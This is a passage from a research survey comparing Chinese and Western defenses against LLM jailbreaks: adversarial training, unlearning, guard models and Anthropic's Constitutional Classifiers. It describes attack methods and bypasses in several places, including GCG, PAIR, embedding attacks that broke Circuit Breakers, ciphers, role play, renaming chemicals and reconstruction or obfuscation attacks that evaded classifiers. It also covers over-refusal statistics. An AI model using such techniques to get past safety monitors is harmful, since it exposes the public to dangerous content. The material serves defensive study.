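α · L(helpful answer to a harmless question) + (1 − α) · L(refusal of the attack)

and repeats both steps 100 times. A smaller α gives more protection and makes the model less useful. The data consisted of 25 harmful prompts and 100 harmless questions. PAT closely resembles Robust Prompt Optimization, the Western search for a defensive suffix, so groups on both sides had turned to adversarial optimization of prompts by 2024.

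| Model | Average ASR, undefended | Average ASR with PAT | MMLU, undefended | MMLU with PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 70.8% | 1.8% | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32.6% | 0.8% | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2% | 2.6% | 64.6 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 78.8 | 77.3 |

The averages cover five attacks. For the two GPT models, the researchers optimized the prefix on two sizes of Vicuna and it still worked, so an operator could use PAT without access to the chatbot's weights. When attackers could target the prefix itself, four of the attacks succeeded 18 to 37 percent of the time on Vicuna. Those rates are much higher than in the main test but well below the rates without a defense.

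The comparison with other defenses needs some caution. On Vicuna, all five attacks succeeded as often with self-reminder as with no defense. SafeDecoding, by Xu and colleagues, had reported that self-reminder more than halved GCG's success rate on Vicuna 7B. The two teams may have set up self-reminder differently.

### Attacking hidden states

R2D2 is slow largely because text is made of separate tokens, and a program has to try many replacements to find a better one. The program can adjust a model's hidden states by any amount, so it needs far fewer steps to find a damaging change there. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from American and British institutions, used such changes for latent adversarial training in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

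They treat the model as two parts: f turns the prompt into hidden states, and g turns those into an answer. The attacker adds a change δ to the hidden states, and the two sides work as follows:

attacker: choose δ to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer), with δ below a set size

model: choose θ to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

The size limit matters because a large enough change could force almost any output. The attack changes only the prompt's hidden states, at four layers spread through the model. The team combined this with ordinary refusal training and similar attacks on the embeddings, the numbers that represent tokens before the first layer.

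On Llama-3 8B, the method cut GCG's success rate from 19.7 to 0.9 percent and PAIR's from 8.9 to 3.3 percent, whereas refusal training alone raised PAIR's to 14.3 percent. The team's automated judge probably overstated all these rates, since many of the successes it counted looked false on inspection. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent, but it still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. On Llama-2 7B, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and took about one thirty-sixth of the GPU time. The team still found some jailbreaks by hand.

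Circuit Breakers, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), also acts on hidden states, but it needs no attacker. Training compares the model's hidden states with those of the original model and minimizes two quantities:

- on harmful answers: max(0, cos(**h**_original, **h**_new))
- on harmless answers: the distance between **h**_original and **h**_new

The harmful term reaches zero when the new hidden states are at right angles to the old ones, so the later layers no longer receive the pattern that they previously turned into harmful text. The harmless term keeps the other hidden states as they were. The method aims to interrupt a harmful answer, even one already under way, regardless of how the attacker obtained it. An operator can also detect the interruption in the hidden states and replace the rest of the answer with a message. Schwinn (2024) later broke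 the defense every time by attacking the input embeddings (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*).

Strictly speaking, Circuit Breakers has more in common with Safe Unlearning than with R2D2, since both start from harmful answers and need no jailbreaks. The Tsinghua group treated them as two forms of unlearning and trained both on the same 100 questions. These are the attack success rates on the unseen questions, with over-refusal measured on 250 harmless questions that sound risky:

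| Model and training | Handwritten jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no safety training added | 74.2% | 94% | 87% | 73% | 2.8% |
| Refusal examples only | 27.3% | 77% | 84% | 65% | 5.6% |
| Circuit Breakers | 7.4% | 8% | 1% | 19% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 4% | 5% | 26% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, no safety training added | 67.8% | 91% | 73% | 80% | 4.0% |
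| Refusal examples only | 54.3% | 78% | 68% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3.9% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 29.6% |

The American and Chinese methods blocked attacks about equally well. Counting over-refusal, Circuit Breakers was clearly better on Llama-3.1, while the results on Mistral were mixed. Training on refusals alone did much worse than either method, which supports the idea that a defender should focus on the harmful answer. Neither method lowered the MMLU score by more than a point.

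The starting rates are somewhat inflated. The group fine-tuned the undefended models on ordinary conversations to match the others, which can weaken the safety training they already had. The group called its GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks adaptive, but they were general attacks that did not target unlearning. *JPU* (2026), a newer unlearning method, does train on jailbreaks from five attack methods, and reports lower attack success than Safe Unlearning in nearly every test.

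### Reasoning about safety first

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so developers can train the reasoning for safety as well as the answer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced at the end of 2024, teaches such a model the text of the company's safety policies. The model first learns from examples in which the reasoning applies the relevant policy to a request. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge model with access to the policy rates as compliant. The hope is that a model that reasons about the purpose of a request can apply the policy even when the request is disguised in a way it never saw in training.

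Chinese training methods with a similar aim to deliberative alignment include STAIR from Tsinghua University and SaRO from Peking University, both from 2025. An earlier Chinese method, goal prioritization, had models write a short safety analysis before each answer in 2023. Even the version that retrained the model kept an instruction about priorities in the prompt. Deliberative alignment has no such instruction for a jailbreak to cancel.

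Such training doesn't remove everything the model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes remaining unsafe behavior to the base model, the version before safety training, and uses this link to make answers safer while the model is running.

### How far the two sides can be compared

The main difference between these methods is what they train on, and it only partly follows national lines.

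| Method | Origin | Safety data | Attacks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | China | Human rankings from three rounds | Human red-teaming between rounds |
| Aligner | China | About 50,000 examples with corrected answers | No attack search |
| Safe Unlearning | China | 100 harmful questions with answers | None |
| PAT | China | 25 harmful prompts | Token strings, regenerated throughout |
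| R2D2 | West | Pool of 180 attacks | GCG strings, regenerated throughout |
| Latent adversarial training | West | Harmful prompts with good and bad answers | Changes to hidden states, regenerated throughout |
| Circuit Breakers, as tested at Tsinghua | West | 100 harmful questions with answers | None |

Safe RLHF, Aligner and both large Chinese datasets come from one group at Peking University, so they are better evidence of that group's approach than of Chinese safety training in general. The group also built on American work, including RLHF and Anthropic's data. Comparing Chinese RLHF with American RLHF would probably show more similarity than this section's comparison of Chinese safety training with Western adversarial training.

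A larger dataset doesn't necessarily mean a stronger defense against jailbreaks. BeaverTails has hundreds of thousands of labels because it is used to teach models what people consider harmful across many subjects. R2D2 and PAT start with models that have usually learned some of this already, so they need only enough examples to run an attack.

Safe RLHF requires paid annotators as well as GPUs, so GPU-hours alone understate its cost. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of their own models in under 12 hours on one GPU. The Peking University group says a single machine with eight GPUs, the same number R2D2 used, is enough for RLHF on a 7B or 8B model. The group also employed 28 full-time annotators for its second dataset, at roughly 8 to 9 dollars an hour.

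Over-refusal is harder to compare. The Tsinghua group tested it with harmless questions that sound dangerous, while Sheshadri and colleagues used harmless requests written by GPT-4. The main tests of R2D2 and PAT relied on MT-Bench or MMLU, which measure little about over-refusal. MT-Bench scores also can't be compared directly between papers, because the Tsinghua group graded answers with GPT-4o, which it notes is stricter than the earlier GPT-4, and Sheshadri and colleagues used a shortened version of MT-Bench.

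The attack success rates also measure different things. Safe RLHF's 2.45 percent is the share of answers to a custom set of prompts that people judged harmful. R2D2's 5.9 percent is the success rate of one automated attack, as judged by a trained classifier that counted any clear attempt to comply, even an incompetent one. These figures therefore can't be used to rank Safe RLHF above R2D2. The Tsinghua experiment is the best direct comparison among these studies because it holds the models, training questions, attacks and judge constant, but the researchers who ran it had developed one of the two methods.

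## How do Chinese guard models compare with Llama Guard and WildGuard?

An operator that can't or won't retrain its chatbot can put a guard model around it. Chinese guard models score far higher than American ones on Chinese-language tests run by the Chinese models' makers. Much of that lead comes from political content that the American models' taxonomies largely leave out. A second Chinese group found little of the remaining lead when it reran two widely used tests.

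### How a guard model is made

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described a method that many later guard models follow. The team, at Meta, worked in three steps:

1. They wrote a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm to look for, with guidelines on what counts as each. The first version had six categories, including criminal planning and self-harm.
2. They took prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published and had a Llama model write answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labeled the prompts and answers, which produced 13,997 examples.
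3. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on three-quarters of these. The model reads the taxonomy and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated.

An operator can change the taxonomy without retraining the model because the taxonomy is part of the input. To make the model follow whatever taxonomy it receives, the team sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the label to "safe".

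The probability that the model's first word is "unsafe" serves as a score, and the operator blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Researchers usually combine both kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Most papers multiply F1 by 100.

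F1 is a poor guide to over-refusal. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At a high threshold, a guard flags 70 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones. At a low threshold, it flags 90 and 35. F1 is 80 both times, but the low threshold blocks seven times as many harmless prompts and would be unusable in a real service, where nearly all messages are harmless.

### Guard models from China

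A Peking University group trained an early guard model, BeaverDam, on its BeaverTails dataset. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that BeaverDam builds on Meta's Llama 7B, so the first Chinese and American guards started from closely related models.

The Tsinghua group that developed goal prioritization also built the guard model *ShieldLM* to apply different standards and explain its verdicts (Zhang, Lu et al., 2024). Annotators labeled 14,387 answers in Chinese and English as safe, unsafe or controversial. For each controversial answer, they wrote a strict rule that would make it unsafe and a loose rule that would make it safe. For example, if a user expresses a prejudice and the chatbot changes the subject without correcting it, the answer is safe only under the loose rule.

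ShieldLM was trained to read the operator's rules, give a label and then explain it. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in the training data to fit the human labels. The researchers also added irrelevant rules to about half the examples, so that an operator could use one list of rules for every conversation. ShieldLM followed strict rules 93.4 percent of the time and loose rules 88.6 percent, compared with 50.0 and 87.1 percent for GPT-4. Accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points without explanations in training, and by almost 16 points on one test when the explanation came before the label, perhaps because errors in the explanation then led to wrong labels.

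The rules for what counts as safe can affect a chatbot's safety score more than the choice of guard model does. Human raters judged 90.2 percent of one Chinese chatbot's answers to 420 adversarial questions safe under loose rules and 74.3 percent safe under strict rules. ShieldLM rated 88.8 percent safe under the loose rules and 78.1 percent under the strict ones.

MD-Judge, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is mainly a judge for jailbreak research. In *SALAD-Bench*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) built it because a disguised prompt can confuse both the chatbot and the model that grades its answer. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on public question-answer pairs, including BeaverTails, and on GPT-4-labeled answers to jailbreak prompts. Their taxonomy has 66 categories.

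On answers to jailbreak prompts, MD-Judge had an F1 of 87.3, compared with 82.7 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for the original Llama Guard. Llama Guard scored 58.5 on answers to plain questions, so the jailbreak prompts made it almost useless. On HarmBench, GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than MD-Judge. Li and colleagues use MD-Judge to calculate attack success rates, so its errors also affect their rankings of defenses.

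Qwen (2025), the language-model team at the company Alibaba, trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples, about 27 percent of them in Chinese and 22 percent in English. Qwen3Guard too has a "controversial" label, but Qwen assigned it automatically. The team split the data in half and trained a cautious and a permissive model on each half by varying the proportion of safe examples. Each pair then labeled the other half, and Qwen marked any item on which the two models disagreed as controversial. An operator can treat such items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

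A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, checks an answer while the chatbot is writing it, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also do. It reads each new token once, whereas an ordinary guard has to wait for the end or keep rereading the text. To train it, Qwen had to find the token at which each unsafe answer became harmful:

1. Several models continued the answer from each token, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard labeled the results.
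2. If at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a larger Qwen model checked whether the text so far was already unsafe.
3. The first token to pass both tests became the turning point.

The second test matters because a harmless opening can still be likely to lead to harmful text. The guard, when in use, flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. In 86 percent of 813 answers, its first flag fell in the sentence where people had marked the start of the harm. On average, it scored about two points lower than the ordinary version.

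The newest of the Chinese models, *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a group led from Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus. Its 31 categories are based on Chinese regulations. Its data includes harmful prompts disguised with sound-alike characters, historical allusions and irony, which are common ways of evading moderation in Chinese.

The guard's training resembles adversarial training. An uncensored model rewrote prompts, and the researchers retrained the guard with the rewrites added. They then trained the rewriting model to prefer rewrites that had fooled the guard, and trained the guard again from scratch on a new batch. On the group's own test, F1 rose from 78.9 before any rewriting to 84.4 after one round and 89.8 after two.

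### Guard models from the United States

Meta has released several further versions of Llama Guard. Llama Guard 3 builds on Llama 3.1 8B and uses 14 hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons. It supports eight languages, not including Chinese, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Llama Guard 4, the newest version tested in the 2026 papers, is larger but no better on text. In Qwen's English tests, it averaged 75.9 on prompts and 67.5 on answers, compared with 79.4 and 70.7 for Llama Guard 3.

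WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, found that open guards handled plain harmful prompts reasonably well but did badly on jailbreaks. They also wanted a guard that could detect refusals. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a helpful answer and a refusal are both harmless, so a harm label can't show that the refusal was unnecessary. WildGuard therefore judges separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

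Most of WildGuard's 86,759 training examples are synthetic. They include thousands of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which should discourage the guard from flagging a prompt for its style alone. WildGuard detected refusals with an F1 of 92.8, compared with 64.1 for Llama Guard 2 and 98.1 for GPT-4. As a filter in front of a chatbot, it cut jailbreak success from 79.8 to 2.4 percent, and the team reports no over-refusal.

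Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard is a more recent American model with 8 billion parameters. Qwen tested version 2. Nvidia trained version 3 on Mandarin data as well, according to *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Taiwan.

The last column of the table gives F1 scores on English answers from BeaverTails, the test used for most of these models. Qwen measured all these scores except the one for MD-Judge, which comes from that model's developers.

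| Model | Builder and year | Size | Languages | Training data | Labels | Release | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM | Tsinghua, 2024 | 14B | Chinese, English | 13,252 answers | Safe, unsafe, controversial, with explanation | Public | — |
| MD-Judge | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2024 | 7B | English | Public data and jailbreak answers | Safe, unsafe, with category | Public | 86.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 119 | 1.19 million examples | Safe, controversial, unsafe, with category | Apache 2.0 | 86.6 strict, 85.5 loose (8B) |
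| CHILLGuard | Tsinghua and Harbin, 2026 | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Chinese | 405,007 examples | Safe, unsafe, with 31 categories | CC BY-NC 4.0 | — |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Meta, 2024 and 2025 | 8B and 12B | Eight in version 3, not Chinese | Private | Safe, unsafe, with category | Public weights | 67.9 and 68.6 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI, 2024 | 7B | English | 86,759 examples | Harmful prompt, harmful answer, refusal | Public weights and data | 84.4 |
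| Nemotron Safety Guard 2 | Nvidia, 2025 | 8B | English | Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 | Safe, unsafe, with category | Public weights | 78.5 |

Qwen3Guard's Apache license allows commercial use, but CHILLGuard's license does not. On this test, WildGuard comes within about two points of the Chinese models and is much closer to Qwen3Guard than to Llama Guard. MD-Judge had an advantage because its training data included other examples from BeaverTails.

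### Scores from makers and from others

A guard usually does best on its own maker's test. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish guard models, gives Llama Guard 3's F1 on English answers as 93.9. In Qwen's seven English tests of answers, the same model's F1 ranged from 45.2 to 89.8. ShieldLM beat GPT-4 by 10 points of accuracy on its developers' test set, but by 2 to 7 points on three outside sets.

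Scores for the same model on the same dataset can differ widely between papers. GPT-4 had an F1 of 62.9 on BeaverTails answers in Zhang and colleagues' test and 84.2 in Li and colleagues'. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4, different instructions and different samples, so neither result is necessarily wrong. But a difference of a few points between guards tested in different papers is weak evidence that one is better.

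Qwen's method of averaging also favors its own guard. For each test, the team counted whichever of Qwen3Guard's two modes scored higher, which gave the 8B version an average of 90.0 on English prompts. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing which will do better, and with either mode fixed, the average is about 86. That is almost the same as WildGuard's 85.8 and slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, another multilingual guard. Qwen3Guard leads more clearly on English answers, scoring 83.6 in strict mode against WildGuard's 79.9.

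The strongest reason for caution comes from two English tests that both Qwen and Yu's group translated into Chinese. One consists of prompts from WildGuard's test set and the other of answers from BeaverTails. These are the F1 scores in Chinese:

| Model | WildGuard prompts, Qwen | WildGuard prompts, Yu and colleagues | BeaverTails answers, Qwen | BeaverTails answers, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
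| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88.0 | 73.1 | 87.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 84.8 | 70.0 | 85.1 | 77.2 |
| WildGuard | 82.0 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 66.1 | 78.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| CHILLGuard 8B | — | 80.3 | — | 79.7 |

On the prompts, Qwen3Guard led Llama Guard 3 by almost 18 points in Qwen's test but trailed it by 4 in the test by Yu's group. Translation is one possible cause of the difference. Qwen used its own translation model, which had also translated some of Qwen3Guard's training data, while Yu's group used an older open model. Neither team was neutral, since each was promoting its own guard.

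*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces another rival guard, reports a third set of results that supports the same conclusion. In Chinese, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 82.7 in loose mode and 73.3 in strict mode, while WildGuard scored 80.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 72.0. Changing Qwen3Guard's mode therefore affected the score more than switching to WildGuard did.

Language has some effect on the scores. In Qwen's tests, when the same two sets of prompts were given in Chinese instead of English, scores fell by about 7 points for Llama Guard 3, 6 for WildGuard and 23 for Nemotron, but only 1 to 2 for Qwen3Guard. So training in Chinese helps, but WildGuard performed fairly well without it.

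### What political content does to the scores

Qwen3Guard's taxonomy has a category for politically sensitive topics, defined as demonstrably false claims about governments, history or public figures that could mislead people. CHILLGuard's categories go much further and include inciting subversion of state power, damaging the national image and undermining national unity. A guard that wasn't designed to block such material will score badly on it even if it works as intended.

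Qwen included a private political test in its Chinese averages. On the prompts in that test, WildGuard had an F1 of 17.8, Llama Guard 3 had 19.8 and Qwen3Guard 8B had 88.6 in strict mode. Qwen3Guard's average on Chinese prompts is 26 points above WildGuard's. Excluding the political test reduces that lead to 4 points in strict mode and 8 in loose mode, so most of the apparent advantage reflects a difference in policy.

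Yu and colleagues' test allows a comparison by category:

| Model | Subversion of state power | National security and image | Separatism | Terrorism and extremism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 15.4 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 45.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 30.1 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 78.5 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 79.8 |

The American models do much better on terrorism, a subject that American developers also want to block, but they still trail Qwen3Guard by 22 to 39 points. Some of this gap is probably a real weakness with indirect Chinese phrasing, but some may come from the labels, because a panel of four Chinese language models, one of them from Qwen, classified the prompts as safe or unsafe.

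The scores are therefore comparable only for kinds of harm that both taxonomies cover, and even there the guidelines can differ. A low score on the political categories is a problem for an operator in China who may need them to comply with regulations, but it is irrelevant to someone who wants to know which guard stops more jailbreaks. The right policy can also differ between regions that share a language, yet *TWGuard* points out that Qwen3Guard and Nvidia's guard treat all Mandarin speakers as one group.

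### Having a language model do the checking

A general-purpose language model can also act as the guard. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) runs a second model alongside the chatbot. The team was based mainly at HKUST in Hong Kong, with co-authors elsewhere in Hong Kong, in Singapore and in the United States. While the chatbot starts processing the user's message, the second model receives the same message inside a detection prompt, with instructions to find either a harmful passage or a harmful intention. If the second model outputs "No", the chatbot's answer goes through.

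This resembles intention analysis, but a second model, not the chatbot, looks for the intention. Running both models at once also saves time. The second model usually needs only one word to clear a harmless message, so the chatbot rarely has to wait. In three of the four set-ups tested, more than 95 percent of normal prompts had no delay.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, SelfDefend cut the attack success rate by an average of 60 percent relative to GPT-3.5 alone, to an average of 28 percent. With GPT-4 in both roles, the relative cut averaged 83 percent and the remaining rate averaged 6 percent. With the defense, GPT-4 passed about 3 percent fewer of 805 ordinary prompts, while GPT-3.5 passed as many as before. These prompts came from a general test of instruction following, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal.

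Because GPT-4 is expensive, the SelfDefend researchers had it label 38,961 prompts from an Anthropic dataset and trained Llama-2 7B on the results. The smaller model protected chatbots about as well as GPT-4 did. It beat four other defenses, including Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2, in 19 of 21 combinations of attack and chatbot. A perplexity filter did best in the other two, which both involved GCG attacks. This version of SelfDefend is much like an ordinary guard model, except that it was trained on GPT-4's labels instead of human ones.

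In *SELF-GUARD*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Microsoft trained a chatbot to review its own answers, so the method needs no second model. The chatbot ends each answer with the tag "[harmful]" or "[harmless]", and a simple program can then block any answer tagged "[harmful]". Like Safe Unlearning, the method targets the harmful answer rather than the disguise in the prompt. The team reports that it stopped jailbreaks without making the chatbot less capable.

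SelfDefend works with a commercial chatbot whose weights are private, while Self-Guard requires retraining the chatbot. Self-Guard also puts its tag at the end of the answer, so the operator can't show any of the answer until the chatbot has finished it. The model that writes the tag has read the jailbreak, so an attacker could presumably try to make it write "[harmless]".

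## How do Western labs' deployed classifiers work?

Most guard models cover many kinds of harm and can work with any chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI have also built classifiers for their own chatbots that target a few subjects where misuse could cause mass casualties. Anthropic has published more detail than OpenAI, describing an early prototype of its system, Constitutional Classifiers, as well as a cheaper version and a 2026 redesign.

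In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as strategies that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in one domain. Their main concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Someone without scientific training would need correct help with many steps to make such a weapon and probably couldn't recognize a wrong answer, so an attack that works only occasionally is much less useful to them.

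### From a written list to training data

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Llama Guard reads its taxonomy along with each conversation, but Anthropic uses the constitution mainly to produce training data:

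1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes queries in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
2. Data augmentation adds variety. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
3. A model that has read descriptions of jailbreak techniques writes new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.
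4. The researchers add harmless queries from contractors to reduce false alarms.

If the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data without collecting examples by hand. A classifier trained without the allowed categories could learn to flag chemistry in general. Leaving them out also made the classifiers less robust, presumably because the researchers needed a higher threshold to keep false alarms down.

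### Checking the prompt and the answer

The team fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier checks the prompt and blocks forbidden requests. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, because the output classifier doesn't receive the prompt and might not detect forbidden content in a coded answer.

The output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimizes

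λ · L_text + sum over t of L_harm(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the estimate after t tokens. L_harm is small when p_t is close to y. L_text measures how well the model predicts the next token, and λ sets the weight of this term. Including L_text helps prevent overfitting.

Once the system stops an answer, it can't take the decision back, so the highest estimate so far is what matters in use. Training on that maximum alone is unstable because only one token then affects each update. The researchers therefore moved to it gradually:

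p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

where s_t is the classifier's own estimate at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. This needs only one label for the whole answer, whereas Qwen had to find the token at which each answer became harmful.

### Testing the prototype

The prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers fine-tuned from the same model. Anthropic tested the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying people to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours testing it, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

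Each participant looked for a single strategy that would get answers to ten CBRN questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that Claude typically gave without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average unguarded answer. The researchers described the system's architecture to participants. For most of the program, participants also learned which answers had passed and could try once more.

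None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five. The most successful participant reached six by that standard by combining several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, since partial successes also earned money.

Many of the best reports took advantage of the grading. Some participants reworded the question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the listed details. One report appeared to answer everything, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. An attacker could exploit such an error in a real service even if the classifier was good.

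The prototype resisted jailbreaks, but it was also far too strict to use, refusing about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that the contest counted only universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model that partly answers this. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95 percent of the time with full details and 50 percent of the time with half the details. If the attacker gets full details for 60 percent of the steps, as their best participant did, and half for the rest, the average chance per step is

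0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a process with 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8 percent without safeguards (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million with them (0.77⁵⁰). The researchers call this calculation illustrative, since it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake. Willison's objection is stronger for an attacker who knows most of the process and needs help with only one or two steps.

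### A cheaper version

For the second version, the team fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested them with about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, after discarding prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post accompanying the paper, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86 percent with Claude's ordinary safety training alone to 4.4 percent with the classifiers.

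The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so chemists would have been wrongly refused more often than the average user. A version built the same way for the broader CBRN list wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

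In February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a demonstration system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. Successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could not do. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. The four winners shared $55,000.

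### The 2026 redesign

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that two kinds of attack still got past the separate classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, such as computer code, and has the chatbot reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the chatbot disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier checks only the answer, so it may not flag it.

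These disguises also make the chatbot less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under another. The researchers worry that someone could find a disguise that reduces the chatbot's capability less.

Their first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer along with the conversation before it, so it can detect that "food flavorings" stands for something else. It took 50 percent more compute to run than the two older classifiers.

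The second change was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small one can raise many false alarms because each triggers a second check, not a refusal. About 10 percent of traffic went to the larger classifier. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

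The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's own hidden states:

p_t = σ(**w** · **h**_t + b)

Here **h**_t contains the hidden states at token t from every layer, **w** and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. Claude already computes **h**_t to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27B open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4B classifier.

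Anthropic's probe detects jailbreaks much as JBShield does, but it uses every layer instead of two and has a much larger training set. The probe did worse with fewer layers, which fits the Huazhong group's argument that the most informative layers vary between prompts.

A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that beginning as safe. The researchers first average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position by

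exp(z_t / τ) / sum over all positions of exp(z / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weighting favors high scores. The positions that look most harmful to the probe therefore count most. The probe can give a low score to the harmless start of a harmful answer at little cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer is expensive.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

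z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4 (invented scores), the result is −0.7. The classifier's score has outweighed the probe's positive score, which indicated something suspicious. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. An attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

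| System | Relative compute cost | High-risk attacks found | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

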